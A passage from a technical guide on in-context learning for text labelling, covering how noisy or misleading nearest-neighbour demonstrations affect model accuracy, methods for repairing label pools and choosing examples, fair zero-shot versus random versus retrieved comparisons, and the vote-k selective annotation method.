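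These remedies suit random labels. When most labels in the pool are right, copying the nearest one usually helps, and weakening this copying would discard good evidence along with the bad.

### Three reasons a neighbour's label can mislead

A neighbour's label can be wrong for the query because someone mislabelled the neighbour, because the two texts differ in a detail that changes the label, or because the query lies on the border between two labels. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one a labelled pool has.

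A near neighbour can carry the wrong label because someone made a mistake when labelling it. For example, a clerk might accidentally file "My parcel came late, please refund me" under "delivery". When another customer asks for the same thing, the nearest neighbour shown to the model is the mislabelled message. Anyone who rereads that message will see the error, and correcting its label in the pool solves the problem.

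In a look-alike pair, two similar texts have different labels and both labels are right, so checking the labels will find no error. "My parcel has not arrived" belongs under "delivery" and "My refund has not arrived" under "refund", though they differ by one word. Negation has the same effect in reviews, as in "I would buy this again" and "I would not buy this again". The sign of such pairs in held-out results is a neighbour vote that does poorly where the model does well, as in Narnoli and Surdeanu's comparison on SST-2. A retriever that responds to the detail that decides the label would help.

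Careful people disagree about the label of a query on the border. The message about a late parcel that also asks for a refund is one example, since a shop could reasonably send it to either desk. Its neighbours have mixed labels, all defensible. Errors in such cases concentrate on particular pairs of labels. Google's Flan-PaLM 2, for example, confuses "very negative" film reviews with "negative" ones far more often than with "neutral" ones. Examples from that border or a clearer rule in the instruction can settle such cases.

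To find out which problem dominates, one can collect held-out inputs that the model labels correctly without demonstrations but wrongly with neighbours, then reread those neighbours.

### Label noise in random and retrieved demonstrations

Studies that find in-context learning tolerates noise usually use random demonstrations. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found that performance hardly changed until more than 40% of the demonstrations were wrong. Their tasks were simple rules, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item of a list, and each prompt had 15 random demonstrations by default. With 40% errors, nine demonstrations still follow the rule, which is enough to identify it. An error late in the prompt did more damage than an early one, so putting the nearest neighbour last, which helped some models in earlier tests, also puts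 its label where a mistake does the most harm.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared random and retrieved demonstrations in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*. On SST-2 and AG News with GPT-Neo, wrong labels barely affected accuracy with random demonstrations but clearly lowered it with nearest neighbours. Most of the paper concerns tasks where the model writes an answer, such as GeoQuery, where it writes database queries to answer questions about US geography. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 2 7B on GeoQuery. An unrelated error is an answer taken from a different task, and a plausible error is a false answer that ChatGPT wrote for the question.

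| Demonstrations | Type of error | No errors | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Unrelated | 28.0 | 23.2 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| Nearest | Unrelated | 44.2 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Random | Plausible | 28.0 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| Nearest | Plausible | 44.2 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 34.9 |

Nearest neighbours did no better than random examples when 40% of the answers were unrelated to the question, and did worse at 60%. Plausible errors did much less harm, probably because an incorrect database query still shows the model the right form. Adding examples did not help when some answers were wrong, and scores were mostly lower with eight examples than with two.

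Current models are still vulnerable to wrongly labelled neighbours. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, gave decision models nearest-neighbour examples from pools with deliberately wrong labels. For each query, the retriever found the 20 most similar texts and the prompt showed at most three per label (ten for yes-or-no tasks). With correct labels, neighbours raised the accuracy of TypeSafe's Jev by 6 to 11 points. When 30% of the pool had a wrong label that was easy to confuse with the right one, Jev lost 7.0 points and six models from other vendors lost 12.6 on average. Four of those six did worse than they had with no examples.

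Even with 10% of the neighbours' labels wrong, Jev was 8.1 points more accurate with neighbours than without them. Newer versions are not necessarily more robust, since Jev 1.14 lost 3.7 points more to wrong labels than Jev 1.13 on the same inputs. Wrong labels also reduced the accuracy of an ordinary chat model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, though Bodner tested it on only one dataset. Putting the examples in the label descriptions instead of a separate block increased the harm on Jev and three other models but reduced it on two.

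In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the label itself. They retrieved neighbours for texts about politics, then swapped two common labels, such as "protest" and "rally", without changing the query or the neighbours' texts and order. The models' answers moved towards the swapped labels. Adding written definitions of the categories reduced this influence but did not remove it. Even with no demonstrations, when they exchanged the definitions among the labels, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for only 3 to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset. So defining the labels in the instruction may not stop neighbours that contradict the definitions from influencing a model's answers.

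Following the labels in the prompt also makes in-context learning useful. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models of several architectures learned reversed labels from demonstrations when those labels were the intended answers. The same ability can also lead a model to learn a mistaken rule from wrongly labelled neighbours.

### When the wrong labels agree

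Showing several neighbours should protect against isolated errors. Suppose, as in the previous section's majority votes, that a task has two labels and each neighbour independently has the wrong one 20% of the time. Copying one neighbour then errs 20% of the time, while a majority of three errs when two or three of them are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%.

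If each of five neighbours independently has a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label, the majority will be wrong 5.8% of the time. A language model that gives most of the weight to the nearest neighbour gets less protection, and its error rate moves back towards 20%.

Labelling errors among neighbours are also rarely independent. The neighbours are similar to one another as well as to the query, so whatever led an annotator to mislabel one of them probably applies to the rest. One annotator may have labelled a whole batch of similar messages. If another language model labelled the pool, it will tend to repeat the same mistake on similar texts. Exact duplicates add votes but no new evidence. If the pool's labels follow a different rule from the one that applies to the queries, all the neighbours can be wrong.

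Suppose the three neighbours' labels are all right or all wrong together for half of the queries, and their errors are independent for the other half. The majority label is then wrong 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2% of the time, so taking the majority reduces the error half as much as it would if all errors were independent. If the three are always right or wrong together, the error is 20%, the same as with one neighbour.

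With many labels, the vote's error rate also depends on whether the wrong neighbours share the same label. Suppose five neighbours each have a 20% chance of being wrong, independently, and ties go to the nearest. If the wrong labels are all the same, the vote is wrong 5.8% of the time, as before. If they are all different, two correct neighbours are enough to win, and the vote is wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

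Bodner's results agree with this. Jev lost 3.9 points when Bodner replaced labels with wrong ones drawn evenly from the whole list, and 7.0 points when the wrong labels were easily confused with the right ones. Jev's accuracy was about 13 to 14 points lower when all the mislabelled neighbours had the same rival label than when their wrong labels were spread out. The other six models lost between 2.8 and 10.1 points in the same comparison. Mislabelling neighbours lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than deleting them.

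When every example in a prompt has the same label, the model can give that label even if it would have answered differently without the examples. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports tests on models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, in which all eight demonstrations had one label and the query belonged to the other class. Accuracy was between 0 and 12%, compared with 51 to 86% in a control with shuffled labels. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels agreed and never when all eight did. These demonstrations were not retrieved neighbours, and the models are small. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a different label from the one all the neighbours shared.

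Agreement among neighbours is therefore useful only if their labelling errors are mostly independent. *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports higher accuracy from neighbours chosen to have consistent labels than from plain nearest neighbours. If the errors in a pool are clustered, this method could select neighbours that are all mislabelled.

### Repairing the pool

Correcting the labels in a small random sample of the pool helps little. Bodner found that auditing 10% of the noisy pool recovered only about one of the 7.0 points that Jev had lost. This is roughly what one would expect, since a random tenth of the pool contains about a tenth of its errors.

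Reviewers can find wrong labels faster by first checking the items where the model's zero-shot answer differs from the recorded label. Suppose a task has two labels, 5% of the recorded labels are wrong, and the model's zero-shot answer is right 80% of the time whether or not the recorded label is correct. The model then disagrees with the recorded label on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 23% of the pool, and those items include 80% of the errors. This check misses mistakes that the model shares with the annotators, which are likely if a similar model labelled the pool.

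Gao, Zhang and colleagues propose an automatic version called local perplexity ranking. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ).

A wrong answer after a question usually raises the perplexity. Some questions have high perplexity even with the right answer, so the method compares each example only with similar ones.

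1. Choose demonstrations as usual, by similarity or at random.
2. For each one, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
3. Compute the perplexity of all five examples, each with its recorded answer.
4. If the chosen example falls in the half with higher perplexity, replace it with the nearest neighbour from the other half.

On SciQ, a science question set, with 60% unrelated answers in the pool, this raised Llama 2 7B's score with nearest neighbours from 29.3 to 48.1. It also improved accuracy on the two classification datasets. However, it sometimes replaces good examples, and with a clean pool it lowered the score on Natural Questions from 20.3 to 19.2. It also needs most of the similar examples to be right. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, its gain with nearest neighbours fell from 10.0 points at 60% unrelated answers to 0.9 at 90%. Errors clustered around an input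 would cause the same failure there, even if most of the pool were correct.

Kang and Song (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, treat wrong labels in demonstrations as a separate research problem and adapt ideas from earlier work on training models with noisy labels. They report that their method protects against the loss of accuracy that wrong labels cause.

### Choosing examples on the border between two labels

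When a query is on the border between labels, the retriever may not rank the right examples highly even if the pool contains them. *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the comment "Ok! I like making friends", whose correct label in the GoEmotions dataset is "love". All four of its nearest neighbours were about friends, but only one had either of the two labels Flan-PaLM 2 was choosing between, "love" and "joy", and the model answered "joy".

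Their method uses the model's own uncertainty to choose the examples.

1. Run the model on every pool item with no demonstrations, and store its answers.
2. Run it once on the query in the same way, and keep the two labels with the highest scores.
3. Go down the list of the query's neighbours, and keep only items whose recorded label is one of those two.
4. Among these, keep only items that the model labelled wrongly in step 1.
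5. Of those, keep only items for which the model's wrong answer was also one of the two labels.

Steps 4 and 5 leave examples that the model itself confused in the same way, with their recorded labels. For the comment about friends, the model answered "love" whether the method stopped at step 3, 4 or 5.

The table gives F1 scores with four demonstrations, averaged over GoEmotions, SST-5 and a dataset of sexist comments sorted into four types. Flan-PaLM 2 comes in a medium and a large version.

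| Demonstrations | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 45.6 | 54.6 |
| Stop at step 3 | 47.2 | 55.6 |
| Stop at step 4 | 48.2 | 55.6 |
| All five steps | 49.8 | 56.2 |

The full method scored 4.2 points higher than plain neighbours on the medium model and 1.6 points higher on the large one. On the medium model, using plain neighbours as demonstrations was worse than using no demonstrations, so part of the 4.2-point gain only makes up for that loss.

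Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model copying labels from its prompt. With their method, 44.2% of demonstrations had the query's correct label, against 30.9% for plain neighbours, so copying gave the right answer more often. The improvement came even though the demonstrations were much less similar to the query. On the dataset of sexist comments, finding four examples that passed step 3 required searching up to 16 neighbours, and finding four that passed all five steps required searching more than 250.

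If the correct label is not among the model's top two, every demonstration this method selects has a wrong label for the query, and copying it makes the answer worse. Step 4 also selects a disproportionate share of mislabelled items, because a correct answer from the model looks like a mistake when the recorded label is wrong. In the earlier example, with 5% labelling errors and a model that is right 80% of the time, the model appears to get 23% of the pool wrong. Wrong labels account for 4 of those 23 points, so 17% of the candidates are mislabelled, compared with 5% of the whole pool. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the share is 50%. A strong model therefore needs a clean pool before this kind of selection. The published gains come from 2023 models.

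Other methods choose the demonstrations that most reduce the model's uncertainty about its answer. Kweon and colleagues point out that these methods must run the language model separately for each candidate and do not account for repetition among the chosen examples. The ambiguity method needs less computation because it runs the model once on each pool item in advance and once more on each query.

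### Training a model with neighbours in its prompts

A team can also train the model to use neighbours by fine-tuning it on prompts that contain demonstrations. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of those demonstrations affects the trained model. They tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translating from English into four languages, writing database queries, and turning requests into formal commands. Each prompt had at most five demonstrations.

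Models trained with random demonstrations ignored close examples. Their accuracy was nearly the same however similar the examples were to the input. When a close example was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations. Models trained with the most similar demonstrations used close examples well but usually did worse when nothing in the prompt resembled the input.

Malu and colleagues used three measurements to find out why, and repeated them as training progressed.

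1. Learning in the weights: compare the model's answer with random demonstrations to its answer with none. If they are alike, the model performs the task from its weights and random examples do not distract it.
2. Learning from context: put a paraphrase of the input, with the correct answer, among random demonstrations. Compare the model's answer with every answer in the prompt, and weight each comparison by how similar that demonstration's input is to the model's input. A high score means that the model used the paraphrase.
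3. Blind copying: take the same prompt and shuffle the answers so that none stands next to its own input. A model that looks up the closest input will repeat whichever answer now stands beside the paraphrase. If its answer instead resembles one attached to an unrelated input, it is copying without regard to similarity.

With random demonstrations, the second score fell steadily during training, so the models lost the ability to learn from context. With similar demonstrations, the models learned less in their weights and copied blindly more than with the other methods, though the rise in copying was mild. When every training example is relevant, training doesn't push the model to learn to tell relevant examples from irrelevant ones.

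Their remedy mixes random and similar demonstrations in training. A fraction 1 − p of the training prompts has random demonstrations, p/2 has the nearest ones, and the remaining p/2 has one demonstration sampled with a preference for similarity and the rest chosen at random. In some of the random and nearest prompts, they also replace one demonstration with a paraphrase of the input and its correct answer. The mixed training kept both kinds of learning without the extra copying, and it was among the best methods at every level of similarity. Results were stable for p between 0.1 and 0.5. Leaving out the paraphrases hurt accuracy when close examples were available, and leaving out the similar examples hurt it at medium similarity.

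None of these tasks is classification, so the size of the effect on labelling is unknown. The third measurement also counts something different from the copying effect of Lyu and colleagues. A model that repeats the wrong answer attached to the closest input passes the blind-copying test, because training should teach that kind of lookup. Mixed training may therefore make a model better at ignoring irrelevant neighbours without making it less likely to copy a wrong label from a close one. Malu and colleagues did not test wrong labels in the pool, so a team that trains this way still has to check the labels.

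## When correctly labelled examples still make answers worse

Correctly labelled examples can still lower a model's accuracy. In Song and colleagues' tests, Llama3.2-1B did far worse on SST-2 with the eight nearest neighbours than with no demonstrations, although SST-2's labels are mostly right. A model may fit a pattern to the examples instead of using what it knows, lose track of the question among long texts, or copy the method from a similar example when the new problem needs a different one. Most of the experiments that separate these causes use science and maths problems, so their numbers do not apply directly to labelling.

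### Fitting a pattern instead of recalling a formula

For *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 problems that need a textbook formula, 12 in each of five subjects. One gives temperature readings from a cooling object. The model has to use Newton's law of cooling to work out the room temperature and cooling rate, then calculate when the object will reach 30°C.

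OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 50 versions of each problem, each with different numbers, once without examples and once with 10. Each example gave the inputs and the correct answer but no working. The examples used the same formula as the question, with numbers drawn at random, so they were not nearest neighbours. GPT-4o then classified each written solution as deriving the answer from a formula, fitting a trend to the numbers, or mixing the two. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 96 of 100 solutions.

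| Subject | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 10 examples | Derived from a formula, no examples | Derived from a formula, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

Derivations became less common in every subject, but accuracy fell clearly only in economics and chemistry. One economics problem asks for consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay, in a market with two firms. Without examples, GPT-5.2 derived the correct value, 1481.5. With examples, it correctly calculated the quantity sold, 66.7, but then found two examples with quantities of 60 and 70 and interpolated linearly between their surpluses to get 1544.8. This was wrong because surplus also depends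 on how steeply demand falls with price, which differed between the markets.

The switch from deriving to fitting explains only part of the loss. GPT-5.2 made 94 more errors in economics with examples than without. Of these, 59 were in solutions that GPT-4o classed as fitted or mixed, and 35 were in solutions it classed as derivations. Accuracy in economics had already fallen to 76.4% with one example, and it was 74.2% with 20.

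Labelled examples improved accuracy in geoscience because many of the questions were ambiguous. Some involve how long a grain takes to sink after a "depth shift", but don't make clear whether the shift adds to the depth or reduces it. Without examples, GPT-5.2 used the right law but subtracted the shift, and it got 26% of these questions right. With examples showing that the shift adds to the depth, its accuracy rose to 100%. Across geoscience, 65 of the 80 additional correct answers were mixtures, which use a formula but take some of its numbers from the examples.

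A problem's subject matters less than whether the model could already solve it. In Jang and colleagues' results for single problems, the 15 on which GPT-5.2 scored below 50% without examples gained 18.7 points on average, and the other 45 lost 8.1. Part of this contrast is automatic, since low scores have more room to rise and high scores have more room to fall. But the changes were often far too large to be noise. The score on one chemistry problem rose from 12% to 78%, and the score on another fell from 100% to 44%.

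Replacing each subject's vocabulary with invented words, while leaving the mathematics unchanged, lowered accuracy without examples to between 2.5% and 14%. With 10 examples, accuracy was between 22% and 40%. GPT-5.2 had apparently been recognising the formula from words such as "demand" and "salinity". Without those words, it had little knowledge for the examples to displace, and they helped in every subject.

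Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy in economics and gained 10 to 18 points in geoscience. Jang and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, including naming the formula, telling the model not to fit patterns, and making it state the formula before it read the examples. Stating the formula first worked best in economics, but accuracy reached only 75.4%, 13 points below the score with no examples.

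Two further controls tested whether accuracy fell because the examples omitted the working. In the first, each of the 10 examples had a full derivation, but for a different problem in the same subject. Economics accuracy rose from 72.7% to 77.5%, so reasoning in the examples recovered about a third of the loss. In the second, the examples showed the derivation for the problem being tested, and accuracy was 98.6% to 99.7% in all five subjects. That score mostly measures copying a procedure, but a retriever should make it possible to copy the right one.

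Nearest neighbours might therefore affect answers differently from these randomly drawn examples. Closer numbers would make interpolation more accurate, though they might also make the model more likely to interpolate. Jang and colleagues did not test this.

### Correct examples of the wrong kind

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the texts of demonstrations but kept every label correct. On SST-2, they reversed the meaning of sentences and changed the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the label from "positive" to "negative". They added distracting facts to logic problems and shuffled the premises, and added irrelevant numbers to maths problems, without changing the answers.

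The table gives accuracy on unedited SST-2 queries, with 32 demonstrations per prompt.

| Edited demonstrations out of 32 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| 16 | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| 24 | 88.2% | 94.9% |
| 28 | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| 32 | 56.9% | 66.0% |

When every demonstration was edited, Llama 2 7B did only slightly better than a coin toss. Replacing the edited sentences with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" caused only mild losses, so the larger losses were not simply due to the models failing to identify the task. The effect of position varied by model. With 24 edited demonstrations, Llama 2 7B did worse when they came last than when they were scattered, while Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first.

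Qiu and colleagues explain the losses as a "contextual evidence shift". A model infers more from its prompt than the rule that links texts to labels. It also infers what the texts look like and which features matter. If most demonstrations turn on a negation, the model may conclude that the obvious reading of a sentence is usually the wrong one, and apply this to queries without a negation. In their formal version, a prompt in which a share ρ of the demonstrations is edited supplies the mixture

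(1 − ρ) × clean evidence + ρ × edited evidence.

The results in the table do not fit a simple proportional reading of this formula. Replacing half of the demonstrations lowered scores by less than two points, while replacing the last four lowered them by 16 and 23. Keeping a few ordinary examples prevented most of the loss.

That protection is less certain with retrieval, because all k neighbours come from one ranking and may share a peculiarity. The edits would also have little effect on retrieval. The average cosine similarity between an original SST-2 sentence and its edited version was 0.92, and 93% of BM25's top eight results stayed the same.

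The edits lowered accuracy much less on logic problems, and the drop was smaller for larger models. On the hardest set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.8% with eight clean demonstrations and 51.9% with eight edited ones, slightly below its 53.0% with none. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 87.1% to 86.6%. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were also almost unaffected on SST-2. Even clean examples sometimes failed to help these models, which may be the more relevant result. Gemma 4 31B solved 87.3% of the hardest logic problems without demonstrations and 85.9% with clean ones.

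### Long examples and the missing question

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. They gave Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, competition problems from MATH500. It solved 87.5% when told only to reason step by step, 68.1% when shown three worked solutions chosen at random, and 26.5% when shown three retrieved by similarity.

Similarity may not explain the worse answers, because the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. The random ones came from all the training problems that the model had solved at least once, while the retrieved ones came only from problems that it had solved on some attempts and failed on others. Those problems were harder and their solutions were longer, so the average prompt grew from 3,859 to 11,112 tokens.

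Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only one retrieved solution, which shortened the prompt to 3,807 tokens. Accuracy was 68.5%, the same as with three random solutions. So similarity is not needed to explain the collapse, and length or difficulty may be enough. Because the test compares one retrieved example with three random ones, it doesn't show whether similar examples would do better or worse than random ones in equal numbers. Both prompts scored about 19 points lower than a prompt with no examples.

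Ministral made many of its errors by solving one of the examples instead of the question. With three retrieved solutions, 64.3% of its answers matched the answer to one of the examples, which accounts for most of its mistakes. With three random solutions or one retrieved solution, the share was about 15%. The problem seems specific to the model. Gemma-4-E4B scored 77.9% with random solutions and 74.1% with retrieved ones.

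Lengthening a prompt can lower accuracy even when its examples are ideal. Zhang and colleagues paraphrased problems so that each test question had a partner with the same solution process. Including one such partner in the prompt gave clearly higher accuracy than including no examples or unrelated ones. Repeating it raised accuracy further at first, but more repetitions lowered accuracy below the score with no examples.

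A shop's customer messages are about 20 tokens long, so ten or twenty of them will not crowd a prompt. But with contracts, medical records or long support conversations, three neighbours may take up more room than the rest of the prompt.

### Similar questions that need different methods

Similar texts often have the same label, but similar maths questions often need different methods. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most similar, the least similar and unselected examples for each query, averaging the results over five open models. On Banking-77, a labelling task, the most similar examples did consistently better than the least similar. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar and the unselected ones, although every example had a correct worked solution.

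In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with and without retrieved examples. The examples were the problems most similar to the question from a pool of about 114,000, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Accuracy fell for all five models on both test sets. On AIME 2025, a contest for strong American school students, it fell by 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the GPQA figures are steadier. The experiment did not include random examples, so it cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of long examples in general.

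Wang and colleagues argue that the models copy steps from problems that merely look alike, but their main illustration is weaker than it seems. The question is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. An example about the same digits splits them into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. That is correct, because the two sums add up to 36 and must differ by a multiple of 11, and with four different digits in each group the only possible difference is zero. The model's mistake was to omit the requirement that the last digit be even.

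In another case, the question was about a row of chairs in which no occupied chair may have both neighbours occupied, which rules out three people in a row. The labelled example shown to the model ruled out two people in a row, and the model applied that rule to the question.

Letting the model reason with the example in view and then answer without it recovered only part of the loss. Wang and colleagues did better with a longer procedure. The model compares the example with the new problem, writes down which techniques carry over, and then solves the new problem from those notes. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34.0% to 48.0%, a gain of about four problems.

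Similar questions caused problems before reasoning models existed. Experiments with Auto-CoT, a 2022 method in which the model writes the worked examples itself, showed that choosing similar questions could repeat the same mistake. If the model misreads one kind of question, its solutions to the nearest questions contain that misreading, and including them in the prompt reinforces it. Auto-CoT therefore groups the questions into clusters and takes examples from different ones. Unlike those in the other experiments, these examples are wrong, but the mistakes can't be found by inspecting the original pool because they appear only when the model writes the solutions.

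Worked examples also add little to strong models in other comparisons. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that they mainly make answers follow the expected format and do not improve the reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that examples from the datasets significantly lowered the accuracy of models specialised for reasoning. The most advanced of these models scored lower even with model-written examples than with no examples.

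Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models improve with more worked examples, which seems to conflict with the finding that correct examples can make answers worse. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128. But this rise doesn't rule out a drop between 0 and 16 examples, and GPT-5.2 stayed between 74.7% and 76.0% from 16 to 128. The worked steps also explain only part of the gain. When the researchers replaced every solution with a copy of the first one, Qwen3-8B's accuracy still rose from 57.6% to 65.8%, compared with 67.0% with the proper solutions.

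### Where examples clearly help

Examples help most when they contain something the model could not have known, as in the sinking-grain problem. Another case is the shop's own practice for messages that mention both a late parcel and a refund, which a stronger model knows no better than a weak one. But if someone can write the rule in a sentence, an instruction may work as well as the examples and cost less.

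Current models can also learn an unfamiliar structure from a prompt. A typical puzzle in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) places 16 fruit names on a hidden four-by-four grid.

1. The prompt lists the fruits that a random walk over the grid passes through, one step at a time.
2. It then gives six pairs, such as "lime" and "cucumber", in which the second fruit lies two steps from the first in a fixed direction.
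3. The model has to complete a seventh pair.

Each demonstration is a solved puzzle with the fruits in different places, so its answer doesn't help with the query. With 32 demonstrations and reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra was right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing at random among the 16 fruits.

Some of the gain comes from elimination. The six pairs and the query use up 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that has learned never to repeat a fruit can guess among the remaining three. To test whether elimination explained the whole gain, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the query's walk, which destroys the map but leaves elimination possible. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse, so they were using the map as well. The demonstrations were random puzzles, not neighbours of the query. They taught the models how to use information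 already in the question, and the models had no memorised answer that the demonstrations could displace.

### Which tasks to worry about

Taken together, these results suggest a few things to check before adding examples.

The most useful predictor of whether examples will help is the model's accuracy without them. Examples mostly lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on problems it could already solve and raised it on those it could not. A low score is a reason to try examples, but it does not guarantee a gain. Of the 15 lowest-scoring problems in the science study, three did not improve and two got worse.

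Similar inputs often have different answers when the answer depends on a calculation or a chain of steps. In these cases, nearest neighbours may be worse examples than random ones.

Length and the model also matter. The same kind of prompt can have opposite effects on two models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues tested models on the simple task of finding the name between two others in a list. Three random worked examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 31.3% to 46.1% but lowered Ministral-3-8B's from 62.0% to 49.5%. No feature of the task could have predicted both results, so a team has to measure whether examples help its own model.

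### The three-way test

The measurement compares zero-shot answers, answers with random demonstrations and answers with nearest neighbours on the same held-out items. The difference between the first two measures the effect of having examples, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of similarity. Many published comparisons leave out one of the three. Without the zero-shot answers, a comparison can show that nearest neighbours beat random demonstrations but miss that they do worse than no demonstrations.

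| Result | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest best, zero-shot worst | The neighbours' labels are informative | Use neighbours |
| Nearest and random equal, both above zero-shot | The examples teach a format or a general rule | Use a fixed set, or write the rule in the instruction |
| Random best, nearest below zero-shot | Similar items mislead the model | Use a fixed set, or change the retriever |
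| Zero-shot best | The examples displace knowledge or crowd the prompt | Leave them out, or try fewer and shorter ones |

The test is only fair if the three prompts differ in nothing else.

1. Give all three the same instruction, with every label and its definition. Otherwise random examples get credit for listing the labels.
2. Draw the random and the nearest examples from the same pool, in equal numbers. If the nearest ones are much longer, add a version with matched length, as in the Ministral experiment.
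3. Read the answers in a way that does not punish an unusual format. Gemma-4-E4B's zero-shot score on MATH500 was 67.7% with the standard checker. It was 91.1% when another model extracted the final answers from the responses that had failed. Random examples seemed to add 10 points on this test, but they may mainly have taught the model where to put its answer.
4. Allow the same amount of reasoning in all three. A prompt full of bare labels encourages the model to answer at once, while the zero-shot prompt may leave it free to reason first.

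Choosing the right baseline for measuring the effect of examples is harder than it sounds. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 open models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers also forced direct answers by starting the reply themselves and cutting it off after a few words. Switching between these two baselines reversed the measured effect of five examples on arithmetic. For a labelling system, the right baseline is the zero-shot prompt the team would actually use, with reasoning if the budget allows it.

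As when comparing values of k, the accuracy gap between two prompts depends only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up 8% of 800 items, the standard error of the gap is about one percentage point, so a three-point gap would be clear but a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The comparison should also cover each label separately, because an average can hide large gains and losses. Across all 60 science problems, GPT-5.2 scored only 1.4 points lower with examples, but it scored nearly 16 lower in economics and 13 higher in geoscience. A shop might find that neighbours help with "damaged", which it defines by its own rules, and hurt with "refund", which the model already understands. It could then ask the model for a label without examples first, and add neighbours only for labels where they helped. This requires a second run for some queries,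 and the shop needs to check its choice of labels on items it didn't use to make that choice.

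## Labelling a whole dataset from a small labelled set

The methods so far assume that a labelled pool exists, but many teams start without one. Suppose the shop has 20,000 old messages with no labels, and its clerks have time to label 100. The other 19,900 messages are the queries, and the clerks' choice of 100 determines how close each query's nearest labelled neighbour is. A random 100 would include many near-identical complaints about the most common problem and might include none about a rare one.

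### Choosing which items to label by hand

This choice is called selective annotation. In *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022) present vote-k, a method for selecting items that are typical of many others but different from those already chosen.

1. Embed every unlabelled item and list its 150 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
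2. Give each item u the score

   score(u) = Σ 10^(−c(v)),

   where v runs over the unlabelled items that have u on their lists, and c(v) counts the labelled items already on v's list.
3. Label the item with the highest score, update the scores, and repeat until this has used a tenth of the budget.
4. Run the language model on all the remaining items with these first labels as demonstrations. Its confidence in an answer is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.
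5. Sort the remaining items by confidence into as many equal groups as the budget has labels. Discard the most confident tenth of the groups, and label the highest-scoring item in each of the others.

Suppose message P is on the lists of 400 other messages, Q is on 350 and R is on 250. The clerks label P first, and every message with P on its list then counts only a tenth as much. If 300 of the messages that list Q also list P, Q's score falls to 50 + 30 = 80. None of the messages that list R also list P, so R keeps its score of 250 and the clerks label it next.

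Su and colleagues used vote-k to choose 18 or 100 items to label from 3,000 unlabelled items per dataset. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on their five classification tasks.

| Dataset | 18 labels, random | 18 labels, vote-k | 100 labels, random | 100 labels, vote-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 59.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% | 70.7% |
| SST-5 | 39.8% | 47.6% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| MNLI | 36.7% | 41.0% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
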